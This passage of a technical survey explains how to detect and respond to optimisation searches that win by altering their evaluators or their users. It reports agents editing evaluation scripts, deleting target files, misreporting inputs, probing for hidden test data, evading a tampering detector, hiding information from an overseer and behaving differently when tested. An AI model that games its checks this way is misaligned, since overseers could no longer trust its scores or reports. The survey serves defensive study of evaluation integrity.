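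| System | What the search selected on | Offline result | Live result, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Offline scores, then live metrics | No figures for the launched changes | +0.17% on the site section's metric for a new reward (0.13 to 0.22) |
| *MLE Agents* | Offline scores | Weighted prediction error fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388 | +0.23% searches (0.08 to 0.38) |
| *A/B Agent* | A language model's grades, then live metrics | Average grade of 8.1, against 6.7 for the best rival | +4.83% value of goods sold (2.38 to 7.27) |
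| *RecHarness* | Offline scores | Best average results on public datasets, with other models | +0.53% revenue (0.34 to 0.73) |

None of the four papers reports an online result that measures lasting change in users. Their live metrics describe what people did while the new system was running. To find out whether the users had changed, the sites would have had to give both groups the same system afterwards, as Google did with its advertisements.

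The papers do not provide a gap between frozen and live scores either, because their offline and live figures measure different things, such as a prediction error and a number of searches, or a grade and a sum of money. An operator could get comparable figures by replaying logged traffic to estimate the live metric offline, as far as the log allows.

#### YouTube

The YouTube system most resembles Krueger's outer loop. Its agents learn from past live results, so a change that raised the metrics by altering viewers' habits would influence later proposals just as a real improvement would. The system also runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run 1 to 10. In the unit tests, larger populations made the incentive to shape more likely to surface. Trying more candidates in a search may have the same effect, though nobody has tested this on a real site.

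Most of the launched changes concern how the model learns, such as a different training algorithm or a new network structure. The largest live gain, 1.10%, came from a new structure on another part of the site. Changes to the reward deserve more scrutiny because they alter which viewer behavior the ranking model is trained to encourage. The agents' new reward includes whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised the site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for its own section by 0.17%. Either better recommendations or a growing habit of staying on the site could produce these gains.

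On average, the agents' changes outperformed 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the section's metric. The search is therefore effective at raising the metrics, however it does so.

#### Meta

The agent in *MLE Agents* never saw live results. Over 31 days, it completed 1,097 candidate experiments and kept 325 changes. It compared each candidate's prediction error on fixed data with that of an unchanged model trained alongside it. Engineers then tested the final model live once, for about a week. Because the agent's search could not select changes based on users' reactions, it resembles the basic learner in the unit tests, where the incentive stayed hidden from the learner.

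However, live results influenced the agent indirectly, through the people who chose its objective. An earlier version maximized the accuracy of click predictions, but its offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. Li, Liang and Raj attribute this to searches where people were navigating to a known destination, which are trivial to predict. They then gave 70% of the weight to predicting what people do after clicking, because this had matched live engagement better in earlier experiments. If some of those experiments had raised engagement by changing users, the new objective could favour such changes even though the agent uses only frozen data.

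The final model also made the page slower to appear. The agent's score did not include speed, so the agent had no incentive to avoid the delay. The score would not include a lasting effect on users either.

#### Kuaishou

*A/B Agent* tested five strategies in succession, each on 10% of traffic, over eight days in total. The measured gain in the value of goods sold rose from 1.12% with the first strategy to 4.83% with the last, while human experts had reached 2.68% in 14 days. But the interval for the experts' gain is −0.22% to 5.58%. If the tests were independent and the intervals cover 95%, the 2.15-point difference between the agent's final gain and the experts' has a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain it. The agent's improvement from first to last is uncertain for the same reason.

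Jiang and colleagues stress that the last strategy had positive results on all four guardrail metrics, which are meant to catch harm elsewhere, but all four intervals include zero. One of these metrics, sales across the whole platform, rose by only 0.19%, so some of the extra purchases may have replaced purchases in other parts of the app.

Rounds of one or two days leave little time for users to form new habits, so the search could hardly have rewarded a strategy for changing its users slowly. If successive rounds reached the same people, the search might have rewarded a later strategy for the effects of an earlier one, as in the cliffhanger example.

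The system's offline grades correlated with the online outcome, at 0.67 for the overall grade and 0.74 for technical correctness. But the grader reads a written proposal, not a record of users' behaviour, so it could give a high grade to a strategy that works by changing users, especially if the proposal cites past experiments in which similar strategies raised sales.

In *RecHarness*, the agent added a component that looks for relationships within a user's recent shopping behaviour. A seven-day test on 10% of traffic found 0.534% more revenue and 0.559% more "exposure", which presumably counts the advertisements shown. If so, revenue per advertisement barely changed, and the extra revenue is about what the site would expect from showing more advertisements of the usual value. A seven-day test would miss most of any slow change in people's willingness to click, like the one Google found,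 and Ling and colleagues report no longer test.

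## Program search scored by code

When code does the scoring, the environment consists of files and running programs. The operator can copy the files exactly, which allows the most precise version of the comparison. The candidate runs with an evaluator it could alter, and the operator then rescores the same output with a copy the candidate could not alter. The operator does not have to wait for people to change their habits or estimate what they would otherwise have done.

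### Scoring one output twice

Let y be the candidate's output, such as a trained model or a schedule. Let E be the original evaluator and E′ the evaluator as the candidate left it. The live score is E′(y), the frozen score is E(y), and the gap is

E′(y) − E(y).

Luck during the candidate's run affects both scores equally, because both use the same output. If the evaluator always gives the same score for the same output, the gap between an honest candidate's two scores is exactly zero, so even a tiny gap needs an explanation. As before, freezing only the code and its data misses any influence on people.

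This kind of tampering predates language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a search that rewarded programs for matching target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. Scoring the same outputs against a clean copy of the files would have exposed the false scores.

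The deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population. Each would have shown a large gap, although only one had changed anything. Subtracting the baseline's gap removes drift in other settings, but here it would have hidden the problem, because the baseline would have received a perfect score too. It is safer to give every candidate a fresh copy of the evaluator and record which files the candidate changes.

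### RewardHackingAgents

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark built around paired scores. A language-model agent gets a folder with data, a script that trains a model and a script that evaluates it, and edits the files to improve the model's test score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with 7 billion.

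Every episode starts in a fresh folder, and the benchmark logs the agent's edits and the files its code reads. It also records a reported metric from the evaluation script, which the agent may have edited, and a trusted metric from a separate reference script.

An agent can cheat by editing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the test data. Four access regimes block neither route, one of them, or both:

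| Regime | Evaluation | Test data during training | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Natural episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Editable script | Readable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | Clean external copy | Readable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Training access denied | Editable script | Blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Fully locked | Clean external copy | Blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

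The scripted attacks show what is possible in each regime, and each language model was run for 120 episodes per regime. A clean evaluator does not stop leakage, because a model trained on the test answers predicts them correctly, and any correct evaluator that uses the same test data will give it a high score.

The "natural" agents were told only to improve the metric. They ran 240 episodes per regime for each language model. They tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes, and the training script did not read the test data in any of them. The attempts succeeded wherever the evaluation script was editable and failed wherever it was locked.

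The result is zero in the locked regimes because the benchmark replaces the agent's reported metric with the trusted one. Tampering therefore cannot raise the score, however often an agent tries it, and the gap is always zero. In the other two regimes a gap can appear, but the reference script is in the same editable folder, so an agent could alter both scores. To measure the gap reliably, an operator would have to let the agent edit its own evaluation script, compute the trusted score elsewhere, and keep both scores.

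The 50% figure may also describe only one type of agent. Atinafu and Cohen used two natural agents, each for half of the episodes, so the rate would be 50% if one agent edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did. They don't give separate rates for the two agents, so we can't tell from the paper whether this happened. If it did, the result depends heavily on how the agent was set up and is weak evidence of how often agents tamper in general.

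An "attempt" includes any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose, so attempts by models this small might be accidental damage. But Atinafu and Cohen found that reported scores were often well above trusted ones in the regimes with an editable script, and accidental damage alone would probably not favour higher scores.

As a control, the researchers ran an agent that edits nothing. In the mutable regime, its reported and trusted scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. The logs showed no tampering or leakage, so the benchmark classed these cases as inconclusive. It raised no false alarms in any regime.

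All eleven mismatches came from the mutable regime, and none from the 240 control episodes where the evaluation script was editable but training could not read the test data. If mismatches were equally likely in both regimes, a split this one-sided would happen about once in 1,000 times. The paper does not explain the difference. Even paired scores therefore need a control, and a mismatch is much stronger evidence when a log records which file changed.

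Locking the evaluator increased the natural agents' median running time by about 25–31%. Full locking added only about 2% for the control agent, whose episodes are shorter and need fewer checks. Atinafu and Cohen warn that their log can miss files read by programs that a script starts, so stronger monitoring would have to work at the operating-system level.

### Flaws that a second scoring repeats

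A clean copy of a faulty scorer has the same fault. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a fault can distort a search. The paper compares 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks with the results of asking a language model for many independent programs.

On a task to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent one, but the evolved program had placed only 3 of the transactions. The scorer accepted this incomplete schedule and would have accepted it again in a clean copy. The researchers re-ran the leading programs and counted the transactions each one placed. Excluding incomplete schedules reduced the ratio to 1.02.

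Such a program won only 3 of the 120 runs on this task, but one was enough to set the headline figure, which is the search's best result. Selection also spread the exploit within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

A second exploit was harder to find. The task was to plan how to send data across a cloud network at the lowest cost. Each program submitted its plan along with data about the network's connections, and the scorer took prices from that data instead of from the real network. A program could therefore understate the prices to make its plan look cheaper. The plan delivered all the data, so it passed the completeness check, and rerunning the program gave the same false cost. Only comparing the submitted network with the real one exposed the error.

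This exploit had a smaller effect. Two of the 113 winning programs that the researchers could re-run misreported their prices. One of them had led its group, and removing it reduced evolution's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%. The scorers for two geometry tasks validated the programs' output, and the researchers found no exploits among the winning programs for those tasks.

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) found another case of false inputs while searching for cache eviction rules, which decide what to remove when fast memory is full. Each rule declares how many bytes of notes it keeps about each stored object, and the simulator uses that figure to calculate the remaining space. Some rules declared 16 bytes but used up to 40. The main text reports the problem in several rules, including the best one, but the appendix reports it in all fifty.

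Suppose each object takes 100 bytes and the cache holds 14,000 bytes. With 40 bytes of notes per object, the cache has room for 100 objects. If the rule declares only 16 of those 40 bytes, the simulator admits 120. More of the requested objects are then in the cache, and a second run in a clean simulator gives the same inflated result.

A similar search shows that one coding error can be a static flaw or tampering, depending on who owns the code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rules that reduce the memory a language model uses for a long prompt. The model stores data about every token, or piece of text, in the prompt. A good rule discards most of this data with little loss of accuracy.

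Two searches found rules that were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens but discarded none. Both rules scored 95.6, while the full, uncompressed memory scored 95.7. The language model had deleted a few characters that limited a list to its highest-ranked tokens, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. After the researchers restored those characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the same test scored 70.6.

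In a later search, the same characters disappeared from a function that candidates were not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the function as off limits, but the software that applied the edits ignored them. The altered program scored 95.6 at step 1,264 and displaced a legitimate one from step 1,073 that had scored 90.7.

In the earlier searches, the faulty line was in the candidate itself, so scoring it with clean copies of everything else would have given the same result. In the later search, the line was in a protected function. An untouched copy of that function would have discarded the tokens as intended, giving a correct frozen score to compare with the altered program's live score.

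### Which comparison finds which exploit

| Exploit | Same snapshot, clean evaluator | Fresh data, clean evaluator | Different scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files or state, such as deleted targets | Gap appears if the candidate cannot reach the clean copy | Gap appears on the same condition | Not needed |
| False inputs, such as understated prices | No gap | No gap | Needed, to measure the true value |
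| Incomplete work, such as placing 3 of 300 transactions | No gap | No gap | Needed, to check the whole task |
| Leaked answers, such as training on test labels | No gap | Score usually falls | Not usually needed |
| Timing effects, such as tuning until a deadline | Possible gap that varies with machine load | Same variation | Can help by fixing the amount of computation |

The first row depends on what the operator reruns. Dwivedula and colleagues also asked a more capable coding agent to write ten cache rules, and four of them changed internal simulator counters that were meant to be read-only. Because these rules run inside the simulator, they would change the counters again in a clean copy, and the frozen and live scores could match. To get a useful frozen score, the operator would have to save each rule's decisions and count the hits with a separate program.

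Fresh data can reveal leaked answers because the candidate has not seen the new ones. But a lower score on fresh data does not prove a leak, since a winner selected partly by luck will also tend to do worse.

Timing can produce a gap between frozen and live scores without any tampering. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgenticEvolve* that 4 of 90 final programs tuned their own settings until a time limit expired. Such a program can do more tuning on an idle machine than on a busy one. When they rescored the four programs, only one score changed, by less than 0.001. Even that could change the ranking in a search where candidates' scores differ by tiny amounts.

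### Audits of searches that did not succeed in cheating

In AgenticEvolve, language-model agents write programs, run their own experiments and submit candidates for scoring. Peng and colleagues compared it with a version that cannot run experiments. The tasks were packing items into bins, scheduling jobs in a workshop and finding the equation behind a set of data. The agents' code ran as ordinary processes on the host computer, so the researchers later checked the records for forbidden access.

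For the packing and scheduling tasks, the audit covered 90 reported runs and 13 earlier attempts. In the reported runs, 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed the evaluator's location in an error message, but no program used it. Three agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases, for example by guessing the random seed that generated them. One claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1% of its values matched the hidden ones, which is what chance would produce.

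In an earlier equation-finding run, the version without experiments was not supposed to have the training data. But after an error message revealed the evaluator's location, later programs found the data file, used it to work out a frequency in the equation, and reported the result through further error messages. The search then passed the frequency on to agents working in parallel.

The evaluator had not changed, so a clean copy would have shown no gap. If the frequency was correct, fresh data would not have exposed the leak either, because the equation would have worked there too. Only the records of what the programs read could show that the comparison between the two versions was unfair. The researchers shortened the error messages, added a check that rejects programs that open files, and repeated all the equation-finding runs for the version without experiments.

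In the final equation-finding runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract values from the evaluation, but none succeeded. One agent in the version with experiments also searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and did not find it. Peng and colleagues conclude that no program obtained data it was not meant to have, but acknowledge that an audit cannot detect effects that left no trace in the records.

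The scheduling results show roughly how scores change on fresh data when an audit has found no successful leak. Peng and colleagues scored the final programs on the ten random seeds used in the search and on ten new ones. Lower scores are better, and the averages for the nine combinations of three methods and three language models ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 on the original seeds. Eight of the averages were worse on the new seeds, by 0.004 to 0.024, and one was better by 0.003. Luck in selecting the winners could explain this pattern, but so could slightly harder new seeds, since every method faced the same ones.

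*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its own system, describes a rare candidate that moved from snapshots to full deployment. The system searched for a better way to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, but new jobs cannot use them. The search produced a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job, based on the processing power and memory the job needs and the amounts each machine has free.

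A simulator scored the candidates on historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Google then deployed the winning formula across its data centres, where it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements from the deployment confirmed the simulator's results.

In deployment, teams might have changed how much memory they requested once the scheduler treated their jobs differently. The agreement between the frozen and live scores suggests that such reactions had little overall effect, although a company-wide average could hide changes that cancelled out. There was also little risk of the formula corrupting its own score, because it only ranked machines.

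### Why the clean copy needs separate privileges

Like any snapshot, the clean copy must be inaccessible to the candidate, so it needs to run with separate privileges (permissions to read files, change them or use other parts of a computer).

Comparing frozen and live scores is difficult in program search because evaluating a program usually means running it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, point out that a fresh environment does not by itself protect the score if the candidate's code runs there too. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, the scorer applies the agent's changes in a fresh container, an isolated space on the computer. But it reads the result from a test log, where the changed code can print false lines. In other evaluations, agents have altered tests and read stored answers.

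Houlamy and colleagues propose a system called SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results:

1. The agent works in its own environment.
2. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment for testing.
3. A separate program, called the Oracle, holds the expected answers and sends only the test inputs.
4. The agent's code runs on those inputs, and the test environment returns the outputs.
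5. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the score.

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment. Even then, the code cannot read the expected answers or change the verdict directly, because both stay with the Oracle. Each test or group of tests also runs in a new environment, so files left by one cannot affect the next.

The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original scorers on 98.7% of agents' attempts. As part of the conversions, they prepared 429 attacks. The original scorers accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none.

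Stronger attackers, which could read the scoring code but not the answers, did better, though SplitBench still rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the attempts that got through exploited weak tests inherited from the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. Separate privileges had therefore removed much of the opportunity for tampering but left static scorer flaws in place.

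The Oracle must also treat the candidate's output as potentially harmful. In one converted task, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number from the candidate, so a huge number could have crashed the host computer. The RewardHackingAgents benchmark has a related risk because its trusted scorer must load a model file that the agent produced, and some model file formats can run code when opened. Atinafu and Cohen leave such attacks to future work.

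Another way to protect the evaluator is to limit what the candidate can do. Poudel and colleagues propose making the software reject any edit outside the region marked by comments. Dwivedula and colleagues go further and let the language model write only short decision functions in a restricted programming language. Trusted code collects the data, keeps the records and carries out the decisions, so a function cannot overwrite the simulator's counters or misreport its own memory use.

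Such limits can also exclude good candidates. In one test, Dwivedula and colleagues let the language model choose only which of eight preselected objects to remove from a cache. None of the resulting rules had safety violations, but the best one reduced cache misses by only 0.05–7.76% compared with removing the oldest object first, while the standard rule of removing the least recently used object reduced them by 0.04–7.53%. Their less restrictive design lets the model score every object and use richer statistics. For some workloads, it produced rules with up to half as many cache misses as existing methods.

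## Acting on the result

Once the operator has scored a winner again, ruled out the harmless explanations, and traced the gap between its frozen and live scores to a change it made in its environment, the next step depends on what changed and whether people want the change, since a manipulative recommender and a collision warning can have the same gap.

### Five responses

| Response | When it fits | What it gives up |
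|---|---|---|
| Reject the winner | The change does harm and another candidate scores nearly as well | The winner's real improvements |
| Re-rank all candidates by frozen score | No gain from reactions is welcome, and the snapshot predicts well | Every benefit that exists only live |
| Repair the evaluator | The winner altered the scoring code or its data | Time, and comparability with earlier scores |
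| Penalise the measured change | Some change is acceptable and the operator can measure it | Part of the live score |
| Remove the incentive | The operator can name a part of the environment that candidates should not exploit | Every gain that passes through that part, even a harmless one |

Rejecting a single winner doesn't change the search, so related candidates may also win by changing their environment. Re-ranking candidates by frozen score prevents this, but it also discards gains that people want, as with the collision warning.

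Subtracting a share λ of the gap from the live score is a compromise between the two rankings, because

live − λ × (live − frozen) = (1 − λ) × live + λ × frozen.

On the invented video site, the cliffhanger recommender scores 12.0 minutes live and 10.2 frozen. A rival that scores 10.9 in both settings overtakes it only if the penalty weight λ is above 0.61. The penalty applies equally to wanted and unwanted reactions, so it is usually better to target the specific change that caused concern.

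### Rewarding only some effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose freezing only the "delicate" part of the environment, which is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. Everything else may react, and those reactions still count toward the score.

Let Z be the delicate state and U(a, Z) the score of action a in that state. Ordinary training maximizes U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state that follows from a. A path-specific objective maximizes U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the state that would have followed from a default action ā. The candidate gets credit for all the effects of its action except those that come through changes to Z. If the video site treated viewers' habits as Z, the cliffhanger recommender would score 10.2, but a recommender that encouraged creators to make better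 serials would keep its gain.

In the paper's toy example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short one. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river. If the score assumes that the person stays put, the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short route.

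The operator has to supply the default state, and the paper suggests three ways to do so:

- simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy;
- forecast Z with a rule based on how it usually changes;
- hold Z at its present value.

The researchers tried all three on Krueger's simulated news site and treated users' preferences as the delicate state. An outer loop still copied the best recommenders, but it scored them as if preferences had followed the default. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Users' loyalty to the site, which the researchers chose not to protect, changed about as much as before.

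Preferences still drifted, however. They drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. The method removes the incentive to change Z but does not prevent accidental changes to it, so it is safe only if those changes are unlikely to do harm. It also needs a simulator or a good forecast, since experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one step.

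### Asking about an action the agent did not take

When the delicate part is the feedback itself, there is a method that does not require simulating it. In ordinary training, an agent acts and then receives feedback on that action. If the action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted number reinforces the action. Decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, breaks this link:

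1. Draw an action from the current policy and, independently, a second action called the query.
2. Carry out only the first action.
3. Ask a supervisor how good the query would be in that situation.
4. Use the answer to adjust the probability of the query.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which has approval 1, and pressing a button, which has approval 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10. With decoupling, the agent presses the button half the time regardless of the query, so both queries gain 5 on average. Working then earns 6 and pressing earns 5, so the agent learns to work.

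The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let k be the query, δ(k) its approval, c the corruption and π(k) the probability of choosing k. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The expectation E[∇log π(k)] is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so the corruption drops out if it adds the same amount for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own feedback. For example, a recommender that makes viewers fonder of cliffhangers raises approval of cliffhangers in particular.

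They tested the method in a simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The agent's task was to collect apples. An episode counted as tampering if the difference between the feedback the supervisor gave and the feedback the agent read ever exceeded 10. This difference corresponds to the gap between an altered evaluator and a clean copy.

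| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
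| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because an agent that maximizes only immediate approval has no reason to look for the blocks, though it still tampers when it comes across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The results are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so that approval was probably more accurate than human judgement would be.

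*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The method trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then earned rewards for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With *MONA*, it earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

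In another test, a model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but with *MONA* it did not. The hints returned when the researchers based approval on the score a fixed copy of the model earned by making the decision. The overseer must therefore judge the plan itself rather than measure its outcome. The drawback is that the model cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

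### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

An operator can estimate a candidate's influence on people before launch and penalize the candidate for it, rather than ignore it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on logs to infer users' preferences from their choices and to predict how those preferences respond to what users see. They then simulate the new recommender on the modelled users.

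To judge the result, they compare it with "safe" preferences, either the ones users started with or the ones they would develop if recommendations were random. The distance is

D = Σ E[r(x, u) − r(x, u_safe)],

where x is an item the user chose under the candidate, u the preferences the candidate produced, and r the engagement. With the starting preferences as u_safe, D is a gap between live and frozen scores for the same items. The penalised objective adds to the live engagement what the same items would have earned under each set of safe preferences.

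In a simulation, the researchers trained recommenders to maximize long-term engagement with and without the penalty:

| Recommender | Engagement under the preferences it produced | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the gap relative to the starting preferences from 7.57 to −0.93. It also reduced live engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as a slight loss, though a company might not consider it slight.

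These figures use the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which no real site knows. The penalised recommender did nearly as well when the researchers trained it on the learned user model instead. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's gap at 4.30 rather than 7.57. It still ranked the penalised recommender as safer, so it may be more useful for comparing candidates than for enforcing a fixed limit.

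The researchers designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would benefit the recommender. The penalty is also deliberately cautious, so a recommender that introduced someone to jazz would be penalized if random recommendations would not have done the same. More realistic simulated users may help test such penalties. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulate the users. Fifty of these simulated users tended to rate action and horror films higher after a recommender had shown them nothing else, especially after more than 20 pages. Researchers still need to check whether the simulated users' tastes shift as people's do.

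### When the search selects for a small gap

Penalizing an agent for tampering can teach it to evade the detector, as happened in REALab. The detector flagged every episode in which an agent that had not trained against it tampered. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

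A search that rejects candidates with large gaps applies similar pressure. Suppose the video site rejects any gap above 0.3 minutes. Three kinds of shaping worth 1.8 minutes could still pass:

- **Slow shaping.** If half of a habit takes 180 days to form, a two-week test shows only 0.09 minutes.
- **Shaping shared with the baseline.** If the baseline group uses the same changed catalogue, its own gap is 1.5 minutes. Subtracting that from the candidate's 1.8 leaves 0.3.
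- **Shaping stored in the next snapshot.** If each generation adds 0.2 minutes and the site then takes a new snapshot, nine generations can pass one after another.

The operator can weaken this pressure by keeping the gap out of the search's score and using it only to approve or veto the final winner, as Uesato and colleagues suggest doing with a tampering detector. But if the operator restarts the search after every veto, the veto gradually becomes a selection criterion too. The operator can make it harder for shaping to go undetected by comparing finalists with the original snapshot and following some of them for much longer than the search does.

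### Using one holdout many times

A candidate can also get under the limit by luck. Suppose the site takes its snapshot from a holdout, whose viewers no candidate has affected, and measures each gap with a standard error of 0.1 minutes. A candidate with a true gap of 0.5 minutes then has a 2.3% chance of a measured gap below the limit of 0.3. If the site tests 100 such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. Candidates scored on the same snapshot share some of their errors, which lowers this figure, but one lucky error can then help several similar candidates pass. A search that sees every score can also fit its next candidates to the holdout's random quirks.

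Statisticians have several remedies:

- **Count the tests.** To keep the overall chance of a false pass near 2.3% over 100 candidates, the site would have to lower its limit from 0.3 to about 0.15 minutes.
- **Save fresh data.** A second holdout that the operator uses once, for the final winner, gives an honest answer. Splitting one holdout into 100 parts also works, but makes each standard error ten times larger.
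- **Reveal less.** The operator can tell the search only whether a candidate passed. A method called the Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.
- **Add noise.** Thresholdout compares a candidate's score on the search's own data with its score on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the first score, which reveals little about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

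### Candidates that recognise a replay

Both scores are supposed to describe the same behaviour. The collection of digital evolution anecdotes that included the deleted target files also has a case where a test failed because programs behaved differently during it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving faster replication, so he measured every mutant in an isolated test environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying themselves during the test.

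Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. In response, the programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed by luck. Repeating the test would have helped, since a program that performs those tasks half the time has only about a 3% chance of staying inactive through five tests.

A comparison of the two environments would have exposed the programs that stopped copying, because they replicated in one and not in the other. Whether the gap survives depends on what a candidate does when it recognises the test, as these possible scores for the cliffhanger recommender show:

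| Behaviour | Frozen score | Live score in the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes viewers live, recommends normally in the replay | 10.2 | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Stops working in the replay | Near 0 | 12.0 | About 12 |
| Agrees with the log only on visits it remembers as long ones | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Recommends normally in both tests, shapes viewers after launch | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0 until launch |

A program can recognise a replay by checking the date, and language models can often recognise one from its content. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell evaluation transcripts from records of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, each model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

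A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work that measured how far models' compliance with requests depended on the setting they believed they were in. This "compliance gap" was above 1% in only five of 25 models. The effect can also go either way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave more if it believes its surroundings are simulated, and less if it believes someone is testing whether it behaves as its developers intend.

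Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models it studied, simple classifiers could tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models showed "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, in 62–76% of samples from traditional alignment evaluations but only 0.12% of production traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates of three such signals were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters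 less if the task itself causes it, because the same task would cause it in real use.

An operator can also test directly whether a candidate detects the replay, by recording the requests it receives live and replaying them with the same dates and stored information. A candidate without random choices should give the same answers. If it doesn't, the two scores describe different behaviour. This check can't detect a candidate whose behaviour changes only after launch, so the operator has to keep measuring once it serves everyone.

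### One winner, step by step

Suppose a new search on the video site produces a recommender that scored 11.6 minutes live and 10.7 frozen.

1. **Score it again beside the baseline.** With new viewers, the winner scores 11.4 live and 10.6 frozen, and the baseline scores 10.1 and 10.0. The winner's gap exceeds the baseline's by 0.7 minutes, while harmless launches on this site have stayed below 0.3.
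2. **Check the evaluator.** The operator recounts the winner's visits with clean code and data and still gets 11.4. If the figure had dropped, the operator would have repaired the evaluator and rescored every candidate.
3. **Check that the behaviour matches.** When the replay presents the recorded live requests, the winner makes the same choices as before.
4. **Find the change and decide whether people want it.** The winner reminds viewers about new episodes and also starts the next episode automatically. Switching off the automatic start removes 0.5 of the 0.7 minutes, mostly from viewing after the bedtime that people had set in the app. A reviewer who does not work on the search accepts the reminders but not the late viewing.
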